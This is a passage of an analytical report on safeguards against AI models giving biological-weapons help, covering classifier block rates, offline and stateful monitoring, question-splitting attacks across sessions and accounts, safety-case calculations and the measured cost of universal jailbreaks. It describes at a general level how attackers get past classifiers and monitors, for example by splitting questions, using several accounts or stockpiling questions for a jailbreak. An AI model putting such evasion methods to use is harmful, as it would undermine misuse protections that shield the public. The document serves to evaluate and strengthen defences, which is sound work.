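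Anthropic assesses how much risk its models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Neither assessment measures the total risk when some developers have much weaker safeguards. A novice could still get two months of help from another developer's model even if Anthropic's safeguards were sufficient on both measures.

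### Catching someone by his queries

Under the earlier detection formula, a weaker monitor with a 2% chance of catching each dangerous query would catch 2% of people who send one query and 70% of people who send sixty. It would catch about a third of those who send sixty within their first twenty queries, but some others would lose access only after they had received most of the help they wanted.

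Banning a user who already has the one answer he needed achieves little, but the police might still stop him if he has months of laboratory work ahead. The ASL-3 standard lists escalation to law enforcement and keeping the necessary logs as examples of rapid remediation. But one ambiguous question is weak grounds for reporting anyone, because it reveals less about what the user is trying to do than sixty related questions might.

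A company that believes attackers need persistent guidance has a good reason to invest in offline monitoring, which examines traffic after the model has answered. In 2025, Anthropic planned to use it to identify jailbreaks in use and measure how often people discovered them. Anthropic noted that offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they don't have to work as quickly or cheaply. By February 2026 it had de-emphasised offline monitoring, and the only reason it gave was that it hadn't found the measure actionable enough.

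One possible reason is that attackers are rare. Suppose that users have ten million conversations about biology in a month and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. Investigators then have 1,000 false alarms to read. If five real attackers send thirty queries each, a 2% detection rate adds three real alarms. Stateful monitoring, which judges a user's queries together, could help investigators tell the real alarms from the false ones. Alternatively, the real-time classifiers may have blocked so much that offline monitoring found little of interest. Anthropic doesn't say which explanation is right, but if it's the second, Anthropic lost much less by giving offline monitoring a lower priority.

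Either way, the decision weakens the evidence for Anthropic's other claims. Anthropic based its finding that no universal jailbreaks were public on its bug bounty, red-teaming and threat intelligence. These are sensible ways to look for a jailbreak that people are sharing or selling, but they are much less likely to uncover one that a single careful person found and kept private. That kind of jailbreak might show up only in Claude's own traffic.

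Anthropic may rely more on monitoring again. By January 1, 2027, it aims to have a system that can investigate patterns across many users with little or no human involvement. The system will first investigate possible cyber attacks on some of its products. If a shortage of investigators made offline monitoring impractical, automation could make it practical for biology too.

### The safeguards compared

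The table compares seven safeguards under the two threat models. Each entry is a judgement of how much the safeguard would contribute, because nobody has measured the separate effects of most of them.

| Safeguard | Someone who needs dozens of answers over weeks | Someone who needs one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Too weak alone, because public universal jailbreaks get past it | Too weak alone, because even a narrow jailbreak may be enough |
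| Classifier guards | Strong unless he has a universal jailbreak | Must block nearly every attempt at his question |
| Offline monitoring | Potentially strong, with dozens of chances to notice him | Weak, because it finds him after he has the answer |
| Account bans | Interrupt the project and force him to keep opening accounts | Help only if failed attempts trigger them |
| Bug bounties with rapid repair | Strong if repairs take days | Close the jailbreak to later users but don't undo the first use |
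| User vetting | Strong, especially with continued monitoring | Acts before the first answer, but a professional may pass |
| Weight security | Essential, because a stolen model gives him unlimited help | Less important, because few people would steal a model for one answer |

If brief guidance is the main danger, the classifier guards have to provide most of the protection, because monitoring, bans and repairs work best against people who come back. Refusal training also acts before the first answer, but it is weak. It is still the main technical barrier on Anthropic's less capable models, which in February 2026 included Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic accepts this because it believes that even an attacker with full access to those models would get little help from them. If that belief is correct, the argument holds under both threat models, because it doesn't depend on how long the attacker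 uses the models.

Vetting also acts before the first answer, but it is better at excluding novices than experts, because a trained biologist at a real institution looks like someone who should get an exemption. In November 2025 Anthropic began to ask whether an organisation's activities, or its planned use of Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. This may exclude a suspect laboratory, but it is less likely to identify one dangerous employee in a respectable one. Vetting also has to cover everyone with access, and Clubic reports that many of the outside firms recruiting Anthropic's contractors couldn't have screened out even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

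### What the classifier tests measured

Before its May 2025 release, Anthropic tested whether its classifiers would block prompts on dangerous subjects or the answers to them. The classifiers blocked everything Anthropic tested from an internal trial about planning an attack, 72.3% of items from the Virology Capabilities Test (a set of difficult virology questions), and 64.6% of items from the WMDP benchmark.

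Anthropic hadn't expected to block every question in the two public tests, because the tests' creators left out the most hazardous ones. Leaving some questions unblocked seems reasonable for a novice, who also needs help with the dangerous parts of the work. But a trained person may already know those parts, and if the step he lacks looks like ordinary advanced virology, he might get an answer without a jailbreak.

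In another test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions written by an expert, producing about 10,000 examples. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of them, so about 30 got through.

The significance of the 30 that got through depends on which techniques and questions they involved. If one technique accounted for most of them and worked on all 25 questions, it would be a universal jailbreak, and the safeguard would have failed against persistent guidance despite the high block rate. If they came from 30 different techniques that each worked once, a novice could do little with them. Someone with one question would care only whether his question was among those that got through. Anthropic didn't publish this breakdown, which would be more informative than extra precision in the average.

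The 98.3% block rate on attacks from an earlier bug bounty covers only attacks whose answers contained at least half the detail a helpful-only model would give. This threshold sensibly excludes useless answers if the attacker needs a complete account. But it also excludes an answer with a third of the detail, even if that third contains the one thing a trained person wanted to know.

### Retraining, repair and bounties

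A developer can rely on imperfect classifiers if it can repair them quickly. Anthropic tested this approach on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier study with 405 red-teamers. It split the prompts by date, had language models write variations on the earlier attacks, and retrained a classifier on the results. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

The later attacks weren't used in the retraining, so the result suggests that a repair can protect against attacks the developer hasn't seen. But all the attacks came from the same study, and its participants may have used similar methods throughout. Anthropic warns that some attacks will bypass these defences entirely and require new kinds of protection.

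If attempts are independent, lowering the success rate from 11% to 0.53% matters most for brief guidance. Someone with one question has an even chance of an answer after six attempts at the higher rate and after about 130 at the lower. A novice who needs thirty answers and can try each question only once has practically no chance even at 11%. He becomes dangerous if he finds a technique that works repeatedly, and an average success rate doesn't show whether retraining removed all such techniques.

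Retraining the classifier took only 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Anthropic said that deploying it could take days, and expected to make many repairs within 1 to 10 days. More fundamental weaknesses could take weeks or months to fix. Training time therefore probably contributed little to the disappointing repair times Anthropic reported in February 2026. Finding a repair that works, checking that it doesn't block too many honest users and deploying it may all take longer than training.

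Slow repairs could account for most of the time that Claude is open to jailbreaks. A single public jailbreak that took 60 days to repair would leave it open for about one day in six over a year, even if nobody found another. Anthropic said in 2025 that if public universal jailbreaks became much more common than it expected, it would consider costly remedies, which might include larger classifiers or classifiers that examine the model's internal workings. Even a late repair could cut off the rest of a novice's project, but a repair helps against someone with one question only if it is made before he asks.

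Anthropic uses its bug bounty to find weaknesses before attackers do. As of February 2026, it generally ran a dedicated bounty before significantly changing its classifiers. Automated searches may soon find more than the bounties do. In October 2026, Anthropic reported testing its automated red-teaming system on 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

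A fast search helps most with universal jailbreaks, because a developer can repair a shared weakness before the public finds it. It could also help with narrow ones. Human red-teamers earn more for jailbreaks that work on many questions, but a developer can have an automated system spend two days on one question, then move on to the next. The results so far cover only eight questions, and a trained person's question may be unlike any of them. Attackers may build similar systems, though they would have to run them without triggering account bans.

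### The cost of blocking first answers

To protect against persistent guidance, a developer mainly has to keep universal jailbreaks rare and short-lived. To protect equally well against brief guidance, it would have to block nearly every first answer that could help an attacker. The classifiers would probably have to be stricter about borderline questions and cover more subjects, and either change would block more legitimate biology questions.

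In the retraining experiment, attacks became much less successful, but the share of harmless questions that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on some question sets. One of these sets was the biology part of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The questions are unusually advanced, so these rates don't apply to ordinary users, but working biologists might ask questions like them. Anthropic thinks it could reduce the problem by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology.

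Anthropic has since restricted more research that has peaceful uses, mainly because its models became more useful to experts. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes the company's explanation from September that the safeguards on its 2025 models were "directed mostly at preventing access to content that might uplift novices" in recreating known biological weapons. Anthropic believed those models were too weak to help a sophisticated user much with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance, so models such as Claude Fable 5 have safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

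Widening the classifiers' coverage should also reduce the risk from brief guidance, since they now cover more of the questions a trained person might ask. But someone who finds a narrow jailbreak for a newly covered question can still get the answer. The wider coverage also means that a larger number of honest researchers have to do without these answers or apply for an exemption.

Exempting more users also creates risk. If each exempt user has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of misusing the access or letting an attacker steal it, the chance of at least one such event in a year is about 10% with 10,000 exempt users and about 39% with 50,000. Vetting and monitoring could lower these figures. Wider blocking therefore shifts some risk from the classifiers to the vetting process, which is already a weak barrier against trained people.

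Wider blocking could also make jailbreaks more common. Anthropic expected few public jailbreaks partly because its classifiers covered a small number of uses, so few people had an incentive to attack them. If classifiers often block honest biologists' work, some of those biologists may look for a jailbreak and share it. A novice could then use it for months of weapons work, so a developer that blocks much more to stop brief guidance could make persistent guidance easier to get.

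These drawbacks are a reason not to apply the strictest threshold to all of biology, though they don't justify ignoring brief guidance. A developer could instead reserve that threshold for the few questions where one answer might decide whether a project succeeds. To choose them, its experts would have to consider what a trained person is likely to be missing, and their list could be very different from the questions a novice would ask.

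## Harmless-looking questions that add up across sessions and accounts

An AI company can put strict safeguards on the few most dangerous questions and still help a weapon-maker who never asks them. He breaks what he wants to know into smaller questions that a student or a working biologist might ask, then puts the answers together himself. He may send dozens of queries over weeks, which amounts to persistent guidance, but he doesn't need a jailbreak because each query looks innocent on its own.

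A trained person who lacks one answer can also split his question, replacing one the model would refuse with ten it might answer. He then loses some of the advantage of needing little help, because he leaves ten queries in the company's logs instead of one.

### Why a guard can pass every part

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a non-weapons example from OpenAI, which had reported on people who used language models at each step of applying for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview answers, as honest applicants do. A guard that checks one exchange at a time has no grounds to block such a request, and a stricter guard would mostly block honest applicants.

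A user's questions reveal more together than separately. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology, and ten of them are attackers who need answers on three ordinary subjects. Each subject also interests 1% of the other users. A safeguard that checks for questions on only one subject can't distinguish the ten attackers from about 10,000 innocent people. If the three interests were unrelated, only about one innocent person would ask about all three, so ten of the roughly eleven people who did would be attackers.

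People's interests are related, though. If 1,000 of the users work in a field where all three subjects come up, a monitor with access to everything still flags about 100 innocent people for every attacker. That ratio is ten times better than the one from looking at a single subject, but still far from enough to identify anyone.

### A benchmark for split-up tasks

Brown and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how much an attacker gains by spreading harmless-looking questions across sessions and accounts, and how easily a company could notice. Existing tests were poorly suited for this because models rarely refused their questions, which left almost no refusals for an attacker to get around. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

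The researchers had a model rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, the two Claude models refused it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. About one candidate in a hundred survived, which left 50 biology questions. They made another 15 on cybersecurity. Because they used agreement between the strong models to decide which answer was correct, an error those models shared would count as the right answer.

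A small model without safeguards acts as the attacker. It lacks the knowledge to answer the multiple-choice questions itself, so it writes smaller questions, sends them to a model with strong safeguards and uses the replies to choose its answers. Brown and colleagues define uplift as the share of multiple-choice questions the small model gets right with this help minus the share it gets right alone.

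Splitting a question into harmless-looking parts worked best against the models that refused most. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, 18.7% with the best of four jailbreaks, and 50.6% when the questions were split. Gemini 2.5 Pro already answered 64.7% when asked directly, and jailbreaks worked better against it than splitting did. If a developer makes jailbreaks harder, attackers may therefore turn to harmless-looking questions instead.

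The 50.6% score overstates GPT-5's contribution, which was roughly 20 percentage points, because the small model scored about 30% when it answered its own smaller questions. A real attacker also has no list of options to choose from. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions because many of them did not look harmless enough. Each refusal deprived the attacker of some help and could have given a monitor a reason to look more closely.

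The gain also depends on what the attacker can already do. With Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, as the attacker, GPT-5 added nothing measurable and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 12 points. A guarded model adds less when an attacker can already get most of the answers from an open one, although it may still help with harder questions.

### Judging queries and judging users

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector could tell if a smaller question was derived from the refused set or from ordinary WMDP items. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

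| Detector | Judging one query | Judging a user's most suspicious queries together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, as released | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Llama Guard, trained on examples of the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Jailbreaks were easier to spot. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on them as released and 0.89 after training.

The right-hand column shows a stateful defence. For each user, the system stores up to 30 queries that a single-query detector rates most suspicious. When a new query arrives, a language model reads the stored queries together and decides whether to block the user. A simpler version that stored only the most recent queries worked when half of the queries were harmful, but failed when few were. The larger model improved far more when given the queries together, which suggests that spotting the pattern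 takes some reasoning about how the queries relate to each other.

The defence still relies on the single-query detector to select which queries to store. It works only if the queries that make up the attack look at least slightly more suspicious than most of the attacker's ordinary ones. A question that looks harmless enough might never reach the model meant to detect the pattern.

At a setting that caught 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of the users the stateful defence flagged were harmful. The researchers call the remaining 81% to 87% a false positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were mistaken. We can't calculate the share of innocent users who get flagged from these figures.

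The single-query detector looks much worse. Its flags were right 15.6% of the time when one query in ten was harmful and 1.5% when one in a hundred was. Flagging every query would have been right 10% and 1% of the time. The stateful defence's precision stayed roughly the same even when only one query in 4,000 was harmful, which Brown and colleagues present as a dramatic improvement.

This comparison probably overstates the stateful defence's advantage, because it compares the precision of flags on queries with that of flags on users. The result for one harmful query in 4,000 is also hard to interpret. In the main experiment, users had at most 400 past queries. If the same was true here, at least nine in ten of the "harmful" users had not yet sent a harmful query, and a defence could catch 90% of them only by flagging nearly everyone. Its precision would then mostly reflect how many harmful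 users the researchers put in the sample. The rise in AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 is better evidence that memory helps.

### A record, a link and a rule

To detect a weapon project spread across separate conversations, a company needs a record that covers them all and lasts as long as the project. If a novice works for two months and the company deletes his queries after two weeks, it can never review the whole pattern. But two months of someone's questions may also reveal an illness or an employer's unpublished research. Keeping only a user's 30 most alarming queries is less intrusive, but a reviewer would then see a virologist's questions without the ordinary work that might clear her.

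The company also has to know which queries come from the same person. Brown and colleagues assume that it does, and concede that a determined attacker could use several accounts. Sixty queries spread over six accounts leave ten in each record, which looks much more like a student's curiosity. But opening accounts takes effort, and switching between them may look unusual. Companies could make extra accounts harder to open by checking identity or payment details, as banks do. These checks would make monitoring more reliable but end anonymous use for many honest people.

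Finally, the company needs a rule for deciding when suspicious queries justify action. Simply counting them is unfair to heavy users, because each extra query is another chance to flag an innocent researcher. If a system rechecks a user after every query, with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly flagging him each time, it will flag about a third of innocent users by their 400th query. A better rule would consider whether the questions fit together into a harmful project and whether they have an ordinary explanation.

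In biology, a series of questions that looks suspicious often has an ordinary explanation. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND points out that some of the technology behind AI drug discovery could be dangerous in the wrong hands. A scientist developing a drug and an attacker may therefore ask many of the same questions, in much the same order.

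### Why most flagged users are innocent

Even an excellent detector flags mostly innocent people when attackers are rare. With the same million users and ten attackers, a detector that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. About one flag in 1,100 would be right. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 110,000.

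The best detector in the benchmark falls far short of this. If its suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width for harmful and harmless users, an AUC of 0.86 means that it has to flag about 40% of harmless users, or 400,000 in a million, to catch 90% of harmful ones. Brown and colleagues tested models that are small by current standards, so a company could probably do better, but the improvement would have to be several orders of magnitude.

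The benchmark is a poor guide to precision in use, because harmful users are much rarer on a real service than in a test, and precision falls as they become rarer. At the benchmark's precision of 13% to 19%, investigators would read five to eight cases for every real one, which would be quite manageable, but on a real service they would have to read more.

A flag that is right once in 1,100 times can't justify a ban or a report to the police. It could justify a step that is easy to take and reverse, such as having a more capable model review the account or applying stricter classifiers to it for a while. A second check helps most if it uses different information. A check based only on the same questions will probably wrongly flag the same researchers, because their questions most resemble an attacker's.

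### Anthropic's case

Anthropic considered this route in May 2025 and judged it unlikely to succeed because it had designed its classifiers to block attempts to get harmful help through benign queries. It gave no other reason, and a design goal doesn't show how often the classifiers succeed.

In the most relevant test in the same report, the classifiers blocked 64.6% of WMDP items. Brown and colleagues used WMDP as their source of *safe* questions because the earlier Claude models almost never refused them. They also found that the smaller questions an attacker would send mostly resembled WMDP items in a language model's internal representations. If the resemblance holds for Anthropic's classifiers, they would block many of the smaller questions too. The Claude models in the benchmark came out before these classifiers, so its results may overstate how well splitting works against newer models.

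But about a third of the WMDP items got through, and an attacker may not need an answer to every question. GPT-5 somewhat helped the simulated attacker even though it refused more than half of the requests. Anthropic's coverage tests also count each item separately, and none of them measures how much of a larger task someone could complete from the answers that get through, which is what the claim is about.

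Anthropic could test this fairly directly by running the benchmark, or a harder one of its own, against a model with its current classifiers. Brown and colleagues offer the questions under controlled access. The result would be most useful alongside the share of ordinary biology questions that the same classifiers block, because classifiers can always catch more of the harmless-looking questions by blocking more biology questions overall.

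Offline monitoring would be the natural way to catch what the classifiers miss, but in 2025 Anthropic planned to use it to look for jailbreaks, and an attacker who asks only harmless-looking questions doesn't need one. Anthropic's planned automated investigations might detect him if the company extends them from cyber attacks to biology.

### Signals from other companies and suppliers

An attacker may also divide his questions among several companies' models, so that none has the full record. He also has to obtain materials, which no AI company sees. RAND (2026) argued in August that detection should therefore combine signals that look harmless separately but form a clear warning together. Two of the nine measures in its strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks concern detection: monitoring the use of AI models in real time and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.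 Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* lists the behaviour RAND has in mind, such as trying different models, approaching several DNA synthesis companies and buying materials from separate vendors.

A second check needs information that the first didn't use, such as purchases. Suppose suppliers' records show that all nine flagged attackers, but only 1% of the 10,000 flagged innocent people, recently ordered something of concern. Investigators would then have 109 people to look into instead of 10,009, and about one in twelve would be an attacker. The 1% is a guess and may be too low, because the innocent people whom a biology monitor flags often order biological materials.

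Pooling also makes it harder to link accounts. An AI company may know a user by an email address, while a supplier knows a laboratory and a delivery address. To match these records, someone has to hold identifying information from both, mostly about people who have done nothing wrong. Companies could limit this by sharing only the strongest signals, but that would leave out the weak signals that pooling is meant to combine.

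RAND names several obstacles. Existing safeguards are fragmented across companies, governments and countries, and nobody designed them to work together. No company, agency or nation can build the shared infrastructure alone, and some safeguards will take years to build and test. Several of the nine measures lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Homeland Security News Wire adds that the strategy will require legal clarification.

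Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of US antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from sharing safety information, even when sharing would clearly be beneficial.

Many suppliers may have no signals to share. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, 2026) report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers of synthetic DNA and similar molecules have publicly identifiable screening. They attribute the shortfall in many countries to governments not having dealt with the subject yet, rather than to opposition. If an attacker orders from a company that doesn't screen, the pooled record will be missing that order, however well the AI companies cooperate.

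Someone also has to read the results. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping records of how people use specialised AI tools for designing biological molecules, which synthesis companies could pilot voluntarily. The paper notes that institutions have limited capacity to review such records and act on them, and recommends designing the governance before investing further in the technology. This seems the right order, since a shared database that produces thousands of false alarms would mainly expose honest researchers to suspicion.

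If these obstacles can be overcome, pooling could help even against a trained person who asks a model only one question, because he may still have to buy equipment and materials. But if he works in a legitimate laboratory, his orders may look as ordinary as his question did. RAND expects that access controls may not stop sophisticated or well-resourced groups, and aims instead to deter them by raising the cost of an attack and the chance of getting caught.

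## Safety cases and standards that measure the attacker's effort

A developer can measure how much work an attacker has to do to get any given number of answers, estimate how many attackers would do that much work, and calculate the resulting harm. It then doesn't have to decide in advance whether attackers need one answer or sixty. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such a calculation for an imaginary company's AI assistant. Some of the team belong to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the purpose is to help a company decide which red-teaming figures are good enough for it to release a model.

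Anthropic settled for a qualitative test because it saw no sound basis for a numerical limit. Clymer and colleagues instead ask a company to set a numerical limit on the harm it will accept from misuse of its assistant, for instance in expected deaths or financial damage a year, and then to argue that the assistant stays below it.

### From red-teaming to expected harm

The company first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a weapon-maker would want at each stage of his project. Red-teamers then try to get answers from the guarded assistant. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. The company plots each red-teamer's fulfilled requests against hours worked, then combines the curves and extends them to larger numbers of requests.

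The company tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the company adds hours to their totals each time it would have banned them. A second team tries to get round the identity checks to work out how many hours to add. Experts estimate the time for illegal methods, which the team can't try.

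The next step converts hours into risk. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one and *P* the average chance that an attempt succeeds, given how long different attackers persist. The yearly risk is *a* × *D* × *P*. The company calculates this risk once without its assistant and once with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

To find *P* for the guarded assistant, the company starts with the unguarded one and adds the delay that the safeguards cause. An attacker who makes *Q* useful requests a day has made *r* of them after *r*/*Q* days. Getting past the safeguards for those requests takes him an extra time *E*(*r*), which the company reads off the red-team curves. His chance of success is therefore the same as before, but he reaches it later:

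*p*(guarded) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unguarded) at time *r*/*Q*

Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can use at most three answers a day. Suppose that he works eight hours a day and needs five hours to get past the safeguards for each answer. Without safeguards, he would have 60 answers after 20 days. With them, he needs another 300 hours, so he reaches 60 answers after about 58 days. If he gives up after 30 days, he has made only as much progress as he would have in about 10 days without safeguards.

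### Which inputs are guesses

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts a year | Expert judgement |
| Time attackers are willing to spend | Expert judgement |
| Damage from a successful attack | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the unguarded assistant | Expert judgement, informed by tests of the model's abilities |
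| Useful requests a day | Expert judgement, informed by the same tests |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-teaming, extended beyond the data |

Only one of the seven inputs comes from testing the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with very uncertain settings, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They think a company can deal with this by choosing values that overstate the risk, but warn that overstating it too much will cause false alarms and unnecessary costs.

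An error in the estimated number of attempts or in the estimated damage produces a proportional error in the result. Suppose a novice succeeds 1% of the time without an assistant and 3% of the time with an assistant that has safeguards. At one attempt a year, the assistant adds one successful attack every 50 years. At ten attempts a year, it adds one every five years. Nobody has data good enough to tell which rate is right, and a company could meet its limit at one rate and far exceed it at the other.

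Both uncertain numbers cancel out, however, if the company calculates the share of the unguarded model's uplift that gets past the safeguards. In this example the share is 2 points out of 19, or about a tenth, whether one person tries each year or ten do. It can't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the company can use it to evaluate the safeguards without guessing how many terrorists there are. A company that distrusts its estimate of yearly harm could still publish the share.

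Even with poor inputs, the calculation has an advantage over a qualitative argument, because someone who thinks that attackers need ten answers instead of sixty can change that number and see how much the result changes. They would find it much harder to work out the effect of changing one word in "substantial and persistent guidance".

### After release

Many more people look for jailbreaks once a model is public, so results from before the release soon go out of date. In the example, the company keeps its red team working, lets it search the internet and the black market as attackers would, and recalculates the risk as results come in. If the forecast approaches the limit, the company has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

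Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, so they check whether it is short enough by simulating the worst case. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, and attackers already at work continue at the speed the unguarded model allows. With the example's settings, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, which leaves the company time to act.

This test is stricter than it may seem, because the company has to show that the risk would stay acceptable for a month even if the safeguards failed completely. But the three-month delay exists only because the simulated attackers need a long time to benefit from the jailbreak.

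### When the attacker needs fewer answers

The paper acknowledges that this kind of safety case is hard to justify where a few requests could lead to significant harm. It counts only attempts by novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on the project, and it assumes that no novice succeeds faster. A separate claim in the safety case is that the assistant adds no significant risk in any other way. A company worried about trained people couldn't defend that claim without a second calculation for them.

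In that second calculation, each answer would have to take far more effort to get. Suppose attackers give up after 300 hours of trying to get past the safeguards. A novice who needs 60 answers would reach that limit if each took five hours, and the four people who finished Anthropic's eight-question challenge needed slightly more than five hours per answer on average. For a trained person who needs only one answer, that answer would have to take 300 hours.

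It also matters how the effort is spread across answers. One safeguard might take an attacker five hours to get past for every answer. Another might yield nothing for 100 hours, until he finds a universal jailbreak, and then let him have an answer every ten minutes. The novice, who needs 60 answers, would spend 300 hours on the first safeguard and 110 on the second. The trained person, who needs one, would spend five hours on the first and about 100 on the second. The first safeguard is therefore nearly three times as effective against persistent guidance, but the second is about 20 times as effective against brief guidance. A developer can't rank the two until it has decided which attacker worries it more.

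A month's delay also matters more when people need brief guidance than when they need prolonged access. Suppose 24 people begin a project each year and each keeps trying for 90 days. About six are active at any time, and another two start during the month the company takes to prepare its response. If each needs one answer, all eight can get it before the company acts. If each needs 60 days of access, none can finish in that month, although they keep whatever they have learned. For brief guidance, the company therefore has to respond within hours unless it can show that a month with no working safeguards is acceptable, which would mean it hardly needs the safeguards.

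Clymer and colleagues describe the problem partly as one of speed, since a developer can't respond in time to an attack that takes only a few days. But a slow attack may also need only one answer from the AI, and repairing the safeguards after the attacker has that answer is too late.

The red-team test could make the safeguards look better than they are, because it assumes that a real novice can use only three useful answers a day. The imaginary company retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found. In the test, it also retrains them whenever someone has obtained three answers. But a real novice might save up 30 questions for the day he finds a jailbreak. He could then get all 30 answered before the next retraining, while a red-teamer would have been stopped after three.

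The method would still be useful for studying brief guidance, because the start of each red-teamer's curve shows how long the first answer took. Since red-teamers may choose the easiest requests, that time is probably shorter than a trained person would need for a question he can't choose. A company could instead assign each red-teamer one question and publish the shortest time anyone took to get each question answered.

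It would also have to change how it gives feedback. In the example, red-teamers learn the score of each answer they submit but don't know the right answer beforehand. The paper mentions a harder test for the safeguards, in which the red-teamers know what they are looking for. That test is meant for red-teamers who have already seen the answers, but it also comes closer to the situation of a chemist who can recognise a correct answer.

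### A price for a universal jailbreak

Red-teamers have measured effort in hours and in dollars. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months, but that testers eventually jailbroke every system they tried. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, which suggests that the improvement came from work on safeguards. The hours can be used directly in the calculation above, although a novice would presumably need more time than a professional tester.

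FAR.AI ranked four leading models in July 2026 and found universal jailbreaks for two. It measures an attacker's effort in dollars. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), also sets out a minimal standard for safeguards, under which a model should resist a defined set of widely accessible attacks, and combinations of them, in five domains. Other companies already use the defences needed to meet this standard, so failing it shows that a company has neglected known protections. A model that passes may still be insecure.

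FAR.AI calculated its headline prices, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, by dividing the money spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of trying attacks one at a time and stopping at the first that succeeds universally.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
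|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, so the low prices don't show that a novice could get two months of help with a biological weapon from Grok or Gemini. Those prices are much more worrying for chemical weapons.

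The biological result is weaker evidence than the table suggests. FAR.AI used automated graders, which missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked. If that rate held throughout, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would appear to work on only 67%, below the 75% that FAR.AI requires for a universal jailbreak. The graders may therefore have overlooked some biological jailbreaks, but they can recognise them, since the same method had found ten universal ones in the older Grok 4.3. FAR.AI also found universal jailbreaks for explosives, even though the graders missed 27% of successes there and a perfect jailbreak would have fallen just short of the threshold on average.

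The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak and is 95% confident that an attacker using its method would have to spend at least that much to find one, if one exists. The figure is the same for every entry without a jailbreak, so it can't show which of those models is safest.

Timm and colleagues call safeguards strong when a jailbreak costs more than $5,000. Clymer and colleagues allow their novice up to $30,000, so he could afford that price and even the $14,200. Money alone may not be much of an obstacle to someone planning months of laboratory work. He would also need FAR.AI's tools or the skill to build similar ones, and the price includes neither.

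The attacker's skill makes a large difference. Of 1,000 attacks that FAR.AI assembled at random, 63 were universal in at least one domain for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together, 385 were universal in at least one domain for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which cost more but can work better against the strongest safeguards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the start-up Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

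### The price of one answer

Someone who needs one answer can try each jailbreak once, on that question, without testing whether it works on others. Such testing accounts for much of FAR.AI's price. FAR.AI's simulated attacker tries each jailbreak on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on about a hundred. If the attacker ran the full test on every jailbreak, the price for Grok's chemical domain would rise from $102 to $719.

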